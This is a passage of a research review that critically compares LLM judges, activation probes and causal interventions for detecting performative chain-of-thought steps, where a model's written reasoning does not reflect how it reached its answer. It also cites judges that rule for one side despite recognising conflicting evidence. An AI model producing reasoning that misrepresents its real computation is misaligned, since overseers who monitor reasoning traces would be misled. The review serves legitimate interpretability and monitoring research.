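The judges in the main experiment scored steps for importance and never had to say whether a step was performative. Their low scores can't be used to identify performative steps, because Du and colleagues put every step that isn't consequential into a single group, which they call uninformative. Empty phrases and predictable but necessary calculations therefore get the same label. Someone measuring performative reasoning would want to know whether a judge can separate the two, and the experiment doesn't test that.

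The same caution applies to whole solutions. With thinking mode off, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions had continuations that reached the correct answer more than half the time from every step. With thinking mode on, the share was 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking makes more problems "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model wrote out its reasoning in each continuation, so a high success rate from the first step shows that it reliably solves the problem when it can reason in writing, not that it could have answered without doing so.

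## Do judges and probes label the same steps as performative?

Three studies compare LLM judges with activation probes on reasoning traces, but none had the judge label each step as performative. Boppana and colleagues had the judge guess which answer the model would give, Li and colleagues asked the judge for one label per trace, and *Drop the Act* used a judge to rate whole traces as faithful or not. The evidence on whether judges and probes pick out the same steps is therefore indirect.

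### When disagreement is the measurement

Boppana and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on exam questions from MMLU-Redux and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the probe each predicted the model's answer at successive points in the trace, but the judge could also reply "N/A".

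On the exam questions, the probe was accurate from the start and the judge caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started lower and improved at more similar rates. To put a number on this, the researchers calculated each method's average accuracy at every 5% of the trace, fitted a smooth curve, and took the difference between the two slopes. They call the result the performativity rate, and they also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe:

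| Model and questions | Probe vs. judge | Forced answer vs. judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 is the difference between the slopes of the judge's and the probe's accuracy, not the share of steps that were performative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the trace while the judge's rises from 40% to 95%. Measured over the whole trace, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.45. The rate is high because the judge's accuracy started much lower than the probe's.

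If the probe instead stayed at 90% and the judge at 40% throughout, both slopes and the rate would be zero, even though the text never revealed the answer. The rate therefore measures how much the gap changes, while the researchers' informal definition of performativity is the gap itself. This matters little on the exam questions, because the judge eventually caught up with the probe. But DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond shows only that the gap stayed about the same size. The model had also settled on some of those answers early. At the start of the reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40% of the questions, whereas two independent random guesses would both be wrong 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

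Boppana and colleagues use "performativity" to mean the gap between probe and judge, so we can't also count that gap as evidence that the judge failed. The judge's task was to report what the text revealed. If the text hadn't yet revealed an answer, "N/A" was correct, even if a probe had correctly read the answer from the activations at that point. A small gap would mean that the model's text revealed the answer about as early as its activations did, which wouldn't validate the judge either.

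This definition works only if the judge and the probe are both accurate. A judge that misses hints in the text will produce a gap even when the trace is not performative, and so will a probe that detects an answer before that answer is fixed.

The judge's prompt encouraged "N/A" over early guesses, which could widen the gap. Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could rule the evidence conflicting or insufficient but often ruled for one side anyway. GPT-5.6 Terra did this in 44 cases where the evidence conflicted. When asked separately, it identified the evidence as two-sided in 29 of them and could quote both sides. Claude Sonnet 5 also identified two-sided evidence in 28 of the 45 cases where it had ruled for one side. A judge with this tendency would name an option too soon in Boppana and colleagues' test, and some of its guesses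 would be right, which would narrow the gap. Boppana and colleagues used one judge with one prompt, so the rates could be quite different with another judge or prompt. The contrast between the two sets of questions is harder to explain this way, since the same judge evaluated both.

The researchers trained the probe on exam questions and applied it unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where its average accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.98% to 67.77%. Accuracy would fall if the model settles on an answer later on hard questions, but it would also fall if the probe transfers badly, which would shrink its lead over the judge. Fine-tuning the probe on 19 of the new questions raised accuracy only to 67.78%. That doesn't rule out bad transfer, because the fine-tuning may have barely changed the probe. The learning rate was 0.00001, and probes trained from scratch at that rate had stayed at chance.

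Forced answering is better evidence because it needs no training, and it shows the same contrast between the two sets of questions. Han and colleagues' attention-probe result also makes it less likely that the early readings on exam questions only anticipate the next few words, though it comes from a different and much smaller model.

The comparison between model sizes is less secure. Boppana and colleagues found smaller gaps in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 and suggest that these models reason more genuinely because the same questions are harder for them. But the best probe's accuracy also fell with size, from 73.41% for the 32-billion-parameter version to 55.38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A less accurate probe could produce a smaller gap even if the reasoning were no more genuine. Forced answering can't show which explanation is right because it was unreliable in the smaller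 models.

### Inflection points: agreement between traces, not between steps

The same study also makes a comparison closer to the level of single steps. Gemini marked each trace's inflection points, where the model backtracks, has a sudden realization or reconsiders earlier reasoning. If a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider" while the probe shows steady confidence, the doubt could be performative.

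Traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish had fewer inflection points per step than the others. The rates were 0.020 against 0.045 in DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions, and 0.053 against 0.096 for GPT-OSS. So the judge and the probe agreed to some extent about which *traces* contained uncertainty.

The rates don't quite support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly 15% of its inflection points were in the highly confident traces, and the figure for GPT-OSS is about 10%. The other traces also need not contain a large shift, since they would include a trace in which the probe's confidence stayed at 85% throughout.

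The difference could also come partly from the judge's prompt, which instructed Gemini to be conservative and "only flag genuine course changes". If a confident model writes "Wait, let me double-check" and then repeats its earlier argument, a judge following this instruction won't flag the step, so the count would omit steps that might be performative. The count can still show that genuine course changes are rarer in confident traces, but not that a written "Wait" is usually sincere.

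To find out whether inflection points coincide with changes in the probe's reading, the researchers looked for shifts of at least 20% in the leading answer's probability between consecutive steps. They then checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. The results were inconsistent:

- For DeepSeek-R1 on the exam questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond they were not.
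- For GPT-OSS on the exam questions, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond the pattern reversed.
- In the other direction, inflection points did little to predict later shifts in DeepSeek-R1, but they seemed to come before shifts in GPT-OSS.

These results varied considerably with the window and the size of the shift, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple local relationship. A ten-step window is also a very loose test. GPT-OSS had 0.089 inflection points per step, so if they were scattered at random, about 61% of ten-step windows would contain at least one. Two methods could easily agree by this standard without ever marking the same step.

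A judge and a probe can agree on which traces show uncertainty without agreeing on which steps do, because question difficulty affects both methods. On a hard question, the model is likely to express more doubt and the probe's reading is likely to move more. Suppose a hard trace has inflection points at steps 10, 30 and 50 and probe shifts at steps 20, 40 and 60, while an easy trace has neither. The judge and the probe then agree on which trace is uncertain but not on any of the steps where the uncertainty appears. Agreement between traces may be enough for a researcher who wants to choose questions on which a model reasons genuinely, but it is not enough for one who wants to delete or penalize particular steps.

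The summary on Boppana and colleagues' conference page says backtracking and "aha" moments are strongly associated with large shifts in the model's beliefs, but omits the mixed results for steps. Their company article is more accurate because it says that individual inflection points do not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

### Similar totals

*Drop the Act* gives some evidence on whole traces. The paper trained a model by reinforcement learning and gave no reward for traces that a probe rated as highly performative. To check that the model had not just learned to satisfy the probe, the paper had GPT-4.1 judge 100 of its traces and 100 from an ordinarily trained model, all on programming problems. GPT-4.1 did not see the probe's scores.

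The judge rated 49% of the ordinary model's traces as faithful and 73% of the other model's. The probe's figures were 73.3% and 92.4%. Both methods indicate that the training reduced performative reasoning, but the judge found much more of it in each model than the probe did.

The probe's threshold could explain most of this difference in rates. The researchers counted a trace as performative if the probe's score was at least 0.9. With a threshold of 0.2, the probe would flag 42.0% and 26.7% of the traces, close to the judge's 51% and 27% and within the margin of error for both. But if the threshold is chosen to match the judge's rates, the match isn't evidence that the probe and the judge agree on how many traces are performative.

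The methods may also flag different traces even when their totals are similar. If a judge flags 51% of a set of traces and a probe flags 42%, they could agree on as few as 7% of them or as many as 91%. The paper does not report how often the judge and the probe agreed on individual traces.

A further test in the paper suggests that the judge and the probe may respond to different things. A judge compared pairs of traces, one from each model, and picked the trace with more padding for its length. It picked the ordinary model's trace in 71% of pairs on school mathematics and 72% on tool-use tasks, but only 58% on exam questions and 57% on programming. The reduction measured by the probe was largest on programming, at 19 percentage points, and less than one point on school mathematics, where the probe had flagged almost nothing to begin with.

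The judge's preferences fit the lengths of the traces better. The new training shortened traces by 19% on school mathematics, 18% on tool use and only 4% on programming, and lengthened them by 5% on exam questions. Four sets of tasks are too few to establish that the judge relied on length, and one result is evidence against this. A model trained to write shorter programming traces cut them by about 8%, but the judge found the ordinary model's traces more padded in only 51% of pairs.

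### Is there a "text-activation gap"?

Li and colleagues report the most direct disagreement between judges and a probe-based method. They gave three judges 300 traces in which their detectors had found a mismatch between the logit lens and the text, and asked the judges to assign each trace one of five mismatch types. These types include premature convergence, in which the model commits to an answer at least two steps before the text states it, and confabulated step, in which the answer's probability hardly changes during the mismatch.

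The judges chose premature convergence for 82% of their labels, and their majority verdict matched the detectors' label for only 24% of the traces. Li and colleagues call this disagreement a text-activation gap. They argue that confabulated steps "look like legitimate deliberation" to anyone who inspects only the text, so the disagreement shows how little a text-based judge can detect.

The most striking contrast the researchers report is between the judges' 82% and the 58% of detections that were confabulated steps. Both percentages could be correct for the same traces because, as the researchers acknowledge, the judges labeled whole traces while the detectors mostly counted steps.

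It does not explain the 24%, however, because that figure appears to compare a single label from the judge with a single label from the detectors for each trace. Overlap between the types is a better explanation. The detector for premature convergence fired clearly in 2,123 of 12,004 traces, and at least one other detector also fired in each of those. If the detectors' main label for such a trace is "contradictory state", a judge that answers "premature convergence" is marked wrong, even though the detectors found that too.

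Overlap probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The 2,123 traces are less than 18% of that pool, far below the judges' 82%. The share may have been higher among the 300 traces, which the researchers selected to cover different types of mismatch. They could have checked by counting a judge's label as correct whenever the corresponding detector fired anywhere in the trace, but they don't report that figure.

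It is also unclear what the judges saw. According to the main text, they received only the reasoning text, but according to the appendix, they received it "together with summary signals derived from the current pipeline". The appendix repeats this when discussing the results but does not specify the signals. If they included the step at which the lens detected commitment, the judges had part of the activation evidence, so the study did not compare text alone with activations. A signal that commitment came early would also have given all three judges the same reason to choose premature convergence.

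If the main text is right instead, the judges could not have done their task, because all five types depend on how the lens's reading changes from step to step, and the reasoning text does not show this. A judge could only guess whether the answer's probability had jumped at step 4 or stayed flat after it. The judges' failure to match the detectors would then be weak evidence about whether performative steps look convincing.

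In 82% of cases, the judges labelled the trace as premature convergence, which fits the timing meaning of "performative". In those cases they did not describe the trace as ordinary reasoning, but named a form of the problem that Li and colleagues say the judges overlooked. However, the judges were told that every trace contained a mismatch, and the five types they could choose from did not include faithful reasoning, so it is unclear whether they would have identified the problem unprompted.

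### Why 0.78 and 0.36 describe the same labels

The judges agreed with one another much more than with the detectors. Any two of them gave the same label to between 77% and 82% of the traces, and all three did so for 71%. The two statistics Li and colleagues report for this agreement seem to contradict each other, since Gwet's AC1 was 0.78, which sounds high, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36.

Both statistics correct for the agreement we would expect by chance, using the same formula:

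coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is about 0.80 in both cases. The statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

Fleiss' kappa imagines that judges assign labels at random but use each label as often as the real judges did. Here, premature convergence had 82% of the labels, three other types had about 5.9% each, and the last had 0.3%. The probability that two random labels match is the sum of the squared shares:

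0.82² + 3 × 0.059² + 0.003² ≈ 0.68

Most of the 0.68 agreement expected by chance comes from the dominant label. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which differs from the reported 0.36 only because of rounding.

For AC1, we subtract the same sum from 1 and divide by the number of categories minus one:

(1 − 0.68) / 4 = 0.08

AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 0.78. As the labels become more concentrated, chance agreement rises under kappa but falls under AC1, which treats a strong preference for one label as a sign that the judges are not guessing.

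Li and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa tends to give low values when one label dominates. AC1 is a reasonable choice if we want to know how often another judge would give the same label. But kappa is more informative if we want to know whether the judges can tell the five types apart, because 80% agreement is not much higher than the 68% we would expect if the judges assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they do now.

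When one judge chose a type other than premature convergence, a second judge chose the same type at most 44% of the time. In every 100 pairs of labels that two judges gave the same trace, about 20 pairs disagree, and 36 of the 200 labels are something other than premature convergence. Each disagreeing pair contains at least one of those 36 labels, which leaves at most 16 of them, or eight pairs, where the judges agreed (16/36 is 44%). The judges shared some ability to recognize the other types, but most of their agreement came from both choosing premature convergence, the label they nearly always used.

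The 24% match with the detectors may also be only slightly better than chance. The appendix does not give the number of traces with each detector label. If the 300 traces were split evenly, with 60 per label, a judge could match the detectors 20% of the time by always answering "premature convergence" or by choosing labels at random. The chance-corrected value for a 24% match would then be about 0.05.

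### Agreement among judges does not make them right

Agreement between judges doesn't show that their labels are correct. Three programs that printed "premature convergence" for every trace without reading it would agree completely, with an AC1 of 1. LLM judges can also agree because they share a bias or received the same misleading input. Li and colleagues describe their judges as coming from different model families, but two of the three are Qwen models, which makes a shared bias more likely.

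Judges can also agree moderately with one another while matching human readers poorly. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges rate how comprehensively a model carried out each step of a legal analysis of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement among the judges was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, but each judge's ratings correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. That consensus is a weak standard, because the three human annotators hardly agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.09), and no judge can closely match a consensus that noisy. Neither the low correlations nor the judges' agreement with one another therefore shows whether the judges were right.

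The same study includes labels that are more skewed than Li and colleagues'. The annotators also recorded whether each step was present, and they agreed exactly 97% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so they had few chances to show they could recognize a missing one.

Li and colleagues also had three people label 100 traces, and report an AC1 of 0.71. They take this as confirmation that people can tell the five types apart. But the annotators saw both the text and a summary of how the lens's reading changed over the trace. Someone who sees that the answer's probability stayed flat can apply the definition of a confabulated step without judging the reasoning. Li and colleagues do not report kappa, the distribution of the human labels, or how often those labels matched the detectors' or the judges'. Without the distribution, we can't tell whether the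 0.71 also depends on one common label. Because the annotators worked partly from the lens's readings, even a close match with the detectors would not have been independent evidence that the detectors were right.

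## Do steps written after the model has settled still affect its answer?

Researchers can use a probe to estimate when a model settled on an answer and a causal test to check whether a step affected that answer. If steps written after the model settled never affected its answer, the two methods would largely pick out the same steps, and researchers could use a probe, which takes little compute, instead of thousands of rollouts.

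### Why a settled answer usually survives

There is good reason to expect some agreement, because large reversals have to be rare once an answer is almost certain. Suppose that after step 4 of the 17 × 24 trace, 95% of the model's continuations end in 408. Some continuations may pass through a point where the chance of 408 has dropped to 50% or less. From such a point, at least half end in a different answer. Since only 5% of all continuations do so, at most 10% can ever reach such a point.

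The methods can still disagree. The argument relies on the probability measured from continuations, which a probe's reading may not match. A probe may even detect an answer in the activations that the model doesn't use. Rare reversals can also be the most important ones. In the Python example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe assigned 90% probability to the wrong answer before step 38 overturned it. The argument also covers only text that the model writes itself, not steps that researchers have altered.

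### Cutting the trace at a confabulated step

Li and colleagues tested whether the steps they call confabulated, where the logit lens and the text disagree but the answer's probability barely changes, affect the model's answer. They used traces in which only one of their five detectors clearly fired. In each trace, they chose the confabulated step at which the logit lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, cut the trace there, and made the model answer. They repeated this with a cut one or two steps away and at a random step.

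Across 2,088 traces from eight models, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher at the chosen cut than at the random one, and 2.8 points higher than at the neighboring cut. The researchers argue that cutting at these steps should not help if the model needs them.

The results differed considerably between sets of problems:

| Problems | Traces | Accuracy at the chosen cut minus accuracy at a neighboring cut |
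|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning a route through a graph) | 39 | +0.103 |
| BBH Logical Deduction (ordering objects from clues) | 400 | +0.080 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects (following a series of swaps) | 325 | +0.077 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 400 | +0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 363 | −0.003 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 161 | −0.006 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −0.045 |

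The first four differences are statistically significant and the last three are not. Li and colleagues conclude that late steps are padding on tasks with simple answers, while on mathematics and science the model may still be working out the answer at the chosen step.

The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. If the text around the chosen step had no effect, moving the cut by a step or two should make no difference. The MATH-500 result is consistent with that, though the researchers read it as a sign that the steps might have an effect. A positive difference is harder to explain if the text has no effect, because it means that accuracy changes near the chosen step. Either an earlier cut removes something the model needs, or the text after the chosen step makes its answers worse.

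The study's paired differences compare only one cut with another. Comparing the answer at a cut with the answer from the full trace would better test whether the model needed the steps after the cut.

### Did the choice of step decide the result?

Li and colleagues chose the step with the highest probability for the correct answer, then measured whether the model answered correctly. Much of the advantage may come from this selection method.

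In a hypothetical ten-step trace, the model answers correctly if the trace is cut at step 6 or later, and incorrectly if it is cut earlier. A cut at a random step therefore gives the right answer half the time. If the lens's reading tracks the model's ability to answer, the highest reading will come at step 6 or later, and a cut there will always give the right answer. The difference in accuracy is 0.5, but we would get the same difference by cutting at any step with a high reading, whether or not that step is confabulated.

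The researchers partly recognize this, saying that the advantage over a random cut is larger because they used the detector's signal to pick the step. A neighboring cut is a fairer comparison, but the chosen step is still a peak in the lens's readings, so we would expect accuracy to be a little lower on either side. A fairer test would compare confabulated steps with other steps where the lens gave the correct answer the same probability.

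An opposite bias should favor the control cuts, because some of them come after the text has stated the correct answer. When a confabulated step has a reading above 0.3, the text has not yet stated that answer, since otherwise the two labels would match. The chosen cuts did better anyway, which is some evidence that these models can often answer correctly before their text states the answer.

The test also leaves out the clearest cases of early commitment, where a study of what happens after a model settles would ideally start. The detector for premature convergence never fired clearly on its own, so none of the traces it flagged qualified for the test.

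### The prediction that failed

At "hidden reasoning" steps, the answer's probability jumps although the text shows no change in the answer. In 410 traces, accuracy was 0.046 higher after a cut at one of these steps than after a cut at a neighboring step, and 0.161 higher than after a cut at a random one. Li and colleagues had predicted lower accuracy because they expected the jumps to reflect computation the model needed.

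They then suggested that the answer becomes fixed at a jump, and that the model can already work out that answer from the text before it. To test this, they moved the cut from just before the jump to just after it. In the 73 traces where both cuts were possible, accuracy was 0.027 lower than at a neighboring cut when they cut before the jump, and 0.137 higher when they cut after it.

The researchers think this supports the new explanation, because the later cut keeps the moment of commitment and removes only the redundant text that follows. But the result could also support their original prediction. If the neighboring cuts were about equally difficult in both versions, the model was right about 16 points more often when the trace included the jump, so something at that step seems to have helped. The first test may have missed this because truncation tests whether the answer depends on the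 text after the cut, while the prediction was about the jump itself. With only 73 traces, neither interpretation is secure.

Steps where the lens and the text disagreed with high confidence lowered accuracy by 0.053. But only 38 traces had such steps, so this is a net difference of two traces.

### Replacing a step with text from another trace

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the whole trace except the chosen confabulated step, which they replaced with text of the same length from a confabulated step in another trace. They then asked the model for a short answer. For comparison, they also replaced a neighboring step and a random step that was not confabulated.

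Across 1,733 traces, replacing the confabulated step changed accuracy by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the neighboring step changed it by −0.020, and replacing the random step changed it by −0.021. This design avoids the main problem with the truncation test because the trace keeps its full length.

The researchers conclude that the model "actively ignored" the confabulated steps when it first produced its answer. The experiment doesn't show this, because it leaves all the later text in place and measures only the effect that remains with that text fixed. The model can take its answer from the later text even if it needed the missing step to write that text, just as it can when step 3 of the multiplication trace is deleted but step 4 is kept.

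This may also explain why the other replacements did so little harm. Replacing a random step with irrelevant text lowered performance by only two percentage points, so almost any single step looks dispensable by this test.

The control steps may also have been more important because they can state the correct answer, whereas a confabulated step with a high reading comes before the text has given it. Replacing "The answer is 408" would do more damage than replacing a step that doesn't mention 408. Excluding steps that state the answer would show how much of the two-point difference remains.

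The average also obscures large effects on particular tasks. On PrOntoQA, replacing the confabulated step changed accuracy by −0.088, which the researchers attribute to how closely each step depends on the others. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, they report a change of +0.097, so accuracy apparently rose when irrelevant text replaced the model's own. The confabulated steps affected accuracy on both tasks, and the overall figure is close to zero partly because these effects cancel out.

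### When the answer forms during the writing

The PrOntoQA results suggest that steps are more likely to matter when each one supplies something the next one needs. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of dependence in a much simpler setting, using short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The prompt included worked examples, so the models wrote out each substitution in a fixed format, and they solved nearly all the problems.

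The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. On problems like this one, probes applied to Qwen2.5-7B before the reasoning began identified A at most 17.9% of the time and B at most 50.5%. During the reasoning, the best probes exceeded 97% for both. Accuracy first passed 90% for B in the equation that gives its value, and for A in the last equation, where the model writes its final answer. The pattern was similar in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

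They then used activation patching, swapping in activations from another problem after the model had written its reasoning. This could change the final answer when they patched the reasoning, but not when they patched the problem statement. The answer depended most on the last part of the reasoning, and each step depended on the one before it.

Here the probes and the causal test both indicate that the model relies on its written reasoning to reach the answer. But the traces end as soon as the model has the answer, so they contain almost no text written after it has settled on one. If the models had gone on to check their answers, the experiment could have tested whether those checks affected the answers.

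### Reasoning that the model can do without but still follows

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* covers the opposite case, in which a probe can predict the model's answer before the model writes anything. The researchers asked five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no questions. Their probe uses the activations at the last token before the reasoning. Its direction is the average activation for questions the model ends up answering "yes" minus the average for those it answers "no", and it classifies a new question by how closely that question's activations align with this direction.

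The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 on whether a sentence contains an anachronism and at least 0.993 on whether an action is socially acceptable. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, it was only 0.688 to 0.878.

For each model and task, the researchers then took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and tampered with its reasoning in two ways. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, 2% to 14% of the answers about anachronisms changed. When they replaced it with a version that GPT-5 had subtly altered to imply the opposite answer, 52% to 78% changed.

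The answer was readable in advance and the model rarely needed the reasoning to give it, but bad reasoning could still overturn it. The researchers describe such an answer as "held defeasibly". This reasoning would look performative in a deletion test, but a corruption test would often show that it affects the answer.

On questions about social acceptability, the same kind of misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers, although the probe's scores were about as high. The scores therefore don't show how easily an answer can be changed, so we have to test that by challenging the answer.

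Li and colleagues did this with text the model wrote itself. After a completed trace, they added "Wait, let me verify each step..." and let the model continue. On 40 logic problems from PrOntoQA, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65.0%, so the extra text must have changed at least nine answers. On the science questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 0% to 40%, but this is less convincing. Guessing among four options should give about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model's first answers were often missing or in the wrong format, and the second pass may only have fixed this.

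### Is the readable answer the one the model uses?

If a model relies on the answer that a probe reads, removing that answer from its activations should change what it says. Li and colleagues tested this by direction ablation. Each possible next token has a direction in activation space that raises the token's probability. They measured how far the hidden state h points along the correct answer's direction d, then subtracted a multiple α of that component:

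h̃ = h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, this removes the component completely. But they also used α = 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever value changed the answer's probability most. The remaining component is 1 − α times the original, so α = 10 reverses the component and makes it nine times as large instead of removing it.

The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched between correct and incorrect at the most sensitive of the four layers tested. On the science questions, the rate was between 0% and 10% for every model.

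Some of the switches came from broken output. In one case with α = 5, the model began sensibly and then repeated fragments of the answer word, and in another with α = 10, it wrote only such fragments. The 32-billion-parameter model normally gets 98.3% of these problems right, so almost any serious disruption would count as a switch. Altering random directions by the same amount would have shown how much of the 55% was due to disruption.

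Even a clean result in the late layers would be hard to interpret. The direction comes from the weights that turn the last hidden state into token probabilities, so suppressing it in those layers makes the model less likely to write the answer word, whether or not it had settled on that answer earlier.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt to push the model away from its original answer. They compared this with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers for every model and task, but the random pushes also had substantial effects. The share of answers changed by random pushes often leveled off near 50%, as we would expect if the model had started guessing.

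Sometimes the model's reasoning stayed correct while its answer changed. One trace states that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects that same statement in its answer. This shows that a push can change the answer without first changing the written reasoning. But the researchers were still pushing when the model wrote its answer, and they acknowledge that they may partly have biased which answer token it chose instead of changing an earlier belief. Stopping the push just before the final answer would help to separate these two effects.

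They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe still scored above 0.9 on the anachronism questions, but pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. The researchers suggest that this model relies more on its written reasoning than on the answer present at the start. If so, a probe would place the model's commitment to an answer too early and label useful steps as performative. But the model may use the early answer in a way that this kind of push doesn't change, so the result should be checked with other interventions.

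*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a different kind of study, also found that probes could read answers that had little measurable influence on the model's output. It examined six sizes of the Pythia language models, each saved at eight points during training. The probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly from the earliest saved version, after 1,000 training steps. At that point, the 12-billion-parameter model's own output scored only 0.524 at distinguishing right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance.

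Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. In four of the other five it moved the model away from the correct answer, and in one it helped. These exceptions deserve little weight, because with 48 tests we would expect about two to cross the threshold by chance. In the two largest models, measurement noise was larger than any effect found in the study, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

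Xun describes a delay between stages of training, not between steps of a trace. The models in the study did not write out any reasoning, so we can't use it to determine whether text written after commitment affects the answer. The study does provide a clear example of a probe decoding an answer that the model doesn't give, and a reason to test a probe's direction before assuming that the model relies on it.

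### Making a model use a step it ignored

Zhao and colleagues looked for activations that show whether the model uses a step, rather than which answer it favors. They averaged the activations at the end of steps with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9, then subtracted the average for steps with a score of zero. They call this difference the "TrueThinking" direction.

They tested it on steps into which they had inserted errors. In the engagement test, the model had ignored the error and answered correctly, and they added the direction to the step to see whether the model would now go wrong. In the disengagement test, the error had misled the model, and they subtracted the direction to see whether it would recover. They tried every layer and reported the best one:

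| Test | TrueThinking direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement: correct answers that became wrong | 14.0% to 59.5% | 1.5% to 21.5% |
| Disengagement: wrong answers that became correct | 35.3% to 91.2% | 20.6% to 76.5% |

The ranges cover three models on three sets of mathematics problems. The direction comes from one set but also worked on the other two. The engagement results are fairly strong for two of the models. For the third, based on Llama 3.1, the direction was only slightly better than the alternatives on some problems, and in one case increasing the model's attention to the step worked better.

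The disengagement results are weaker because a random push often restored the correct answer too. Perhaps any disturbance to a faulty step makes it easier to ignore. In the engagement test, *any* wrong answer counted as a success. Getting the specific wrong answer implied by the error would be better evidence that the model had used the step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required this in their lookup problems.

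The most relevant experiment used correct self-checks that the model had ignored. Every sentence in these checks had a True-Thinking Score below 0.005, low enough to count as decorative. After the researchers corrupted the earlier steps, the model followed those steps instead of the check and gave a wrong answer. When they added the TrueThinking direction to the check, the model recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases.

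This figure also comes from the best layer, and since every answer was wrong at the start, any disturbance could only have improved the score. But if even part of the recovery came from the model reading the check, the check contained information that could correct the answer, and the model had failed to use it. It would then be correct both that the step did not affect the answer, as the causal test indicates, and that the step was a sound check, as a judge might conclude.

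## What does each pattern of disagreement reveal about the methods' criteria?

An LLM judge can label a valid check as contributing to the answer even when a causal test finds that it had no effect. A probe adds a third label, whether the model's answer was already settled before the step, so the three yes-or-no labels can combine in eight ways.

In the table below, the judge uses the information rubric, so it flags steps that only repeat earlier text. "Effect" means the answer changed under some causal test. "Settled" means a probe read an answer with confidence above its threshold just before the step. No one seems to have published all three labels for the same steps, so "evidence" in the last column means only that some experiment supports the explanation for steps of this kind.

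| Judge | Causal test | Probe | Typical step | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanation, and a test to separate them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Effect | Not settled | A calculation that later steps use | The model works out its answer as it writes | The edited text misled the model. Patch the activations and leave the text alone | Evidence |
| Contributes | Effect | Settled | A check that overturns a confident answer | The model can revise a settled answer | The probe read an answer the model wasn't using. Force an answer just before the step | Evidence |
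| Contributes | No effect | Not settled | A predictable calculation | The model would have written it anyway | The model never uses the result. Change the result and see if the answer follows | Evidence |
| Contributes | No effect | Settled | A correct check of a finished answer | The model no longer needs the step | The step is a backup. Corrupt the earlier steps and see if this one restores the answer | Evidence for both |
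| Performative | Effect | Not settled | A restatement of the question | The wording steers what the model writes next | Any change there would alter the answer. Substitute a paraphrase | Conjecture |
| Performative | Effect | Settled | A repeated answer that a researcher has altered | The model copies the last answer it read | The model had not really settled. Alter other numbers at the same point | Conjecture |
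| Performative | No effect | Not settled | "Let me think about this" | The step is filler | Many such steps help together. Delete them all at once | Conjecture |
| Performative | No effect | Settled | "So the answer is 408", after a check | The step repeats a finished answer | All three labels only follow position. Compare steps at the same point in traces that settle early and late | Conjecture |

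The evidence comes from experiments described earlier. For calculations, it includes Kudo and colleagues' patching and Bogdan and colleagues' finding that regenerated calculations changed in meaning less often than regenerated plans. For checks of a finished answer, forced answering supports the first explanation, while the ignored checks that Zhao and colleagues revived support the rival explanation. The explanations for steps the judge flags are all conjecture, partly because few experiments distinguish repeated text from other steps with little effect.

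Whether a step can overturn a settled answer depends on the rule for when the probe's reading counts as settled. If the probe must stay confident to the end of the trace, as in Boppana and colleagues' strictest category, researchers can never find a step that changed a settled answer.

### The same text with different labels

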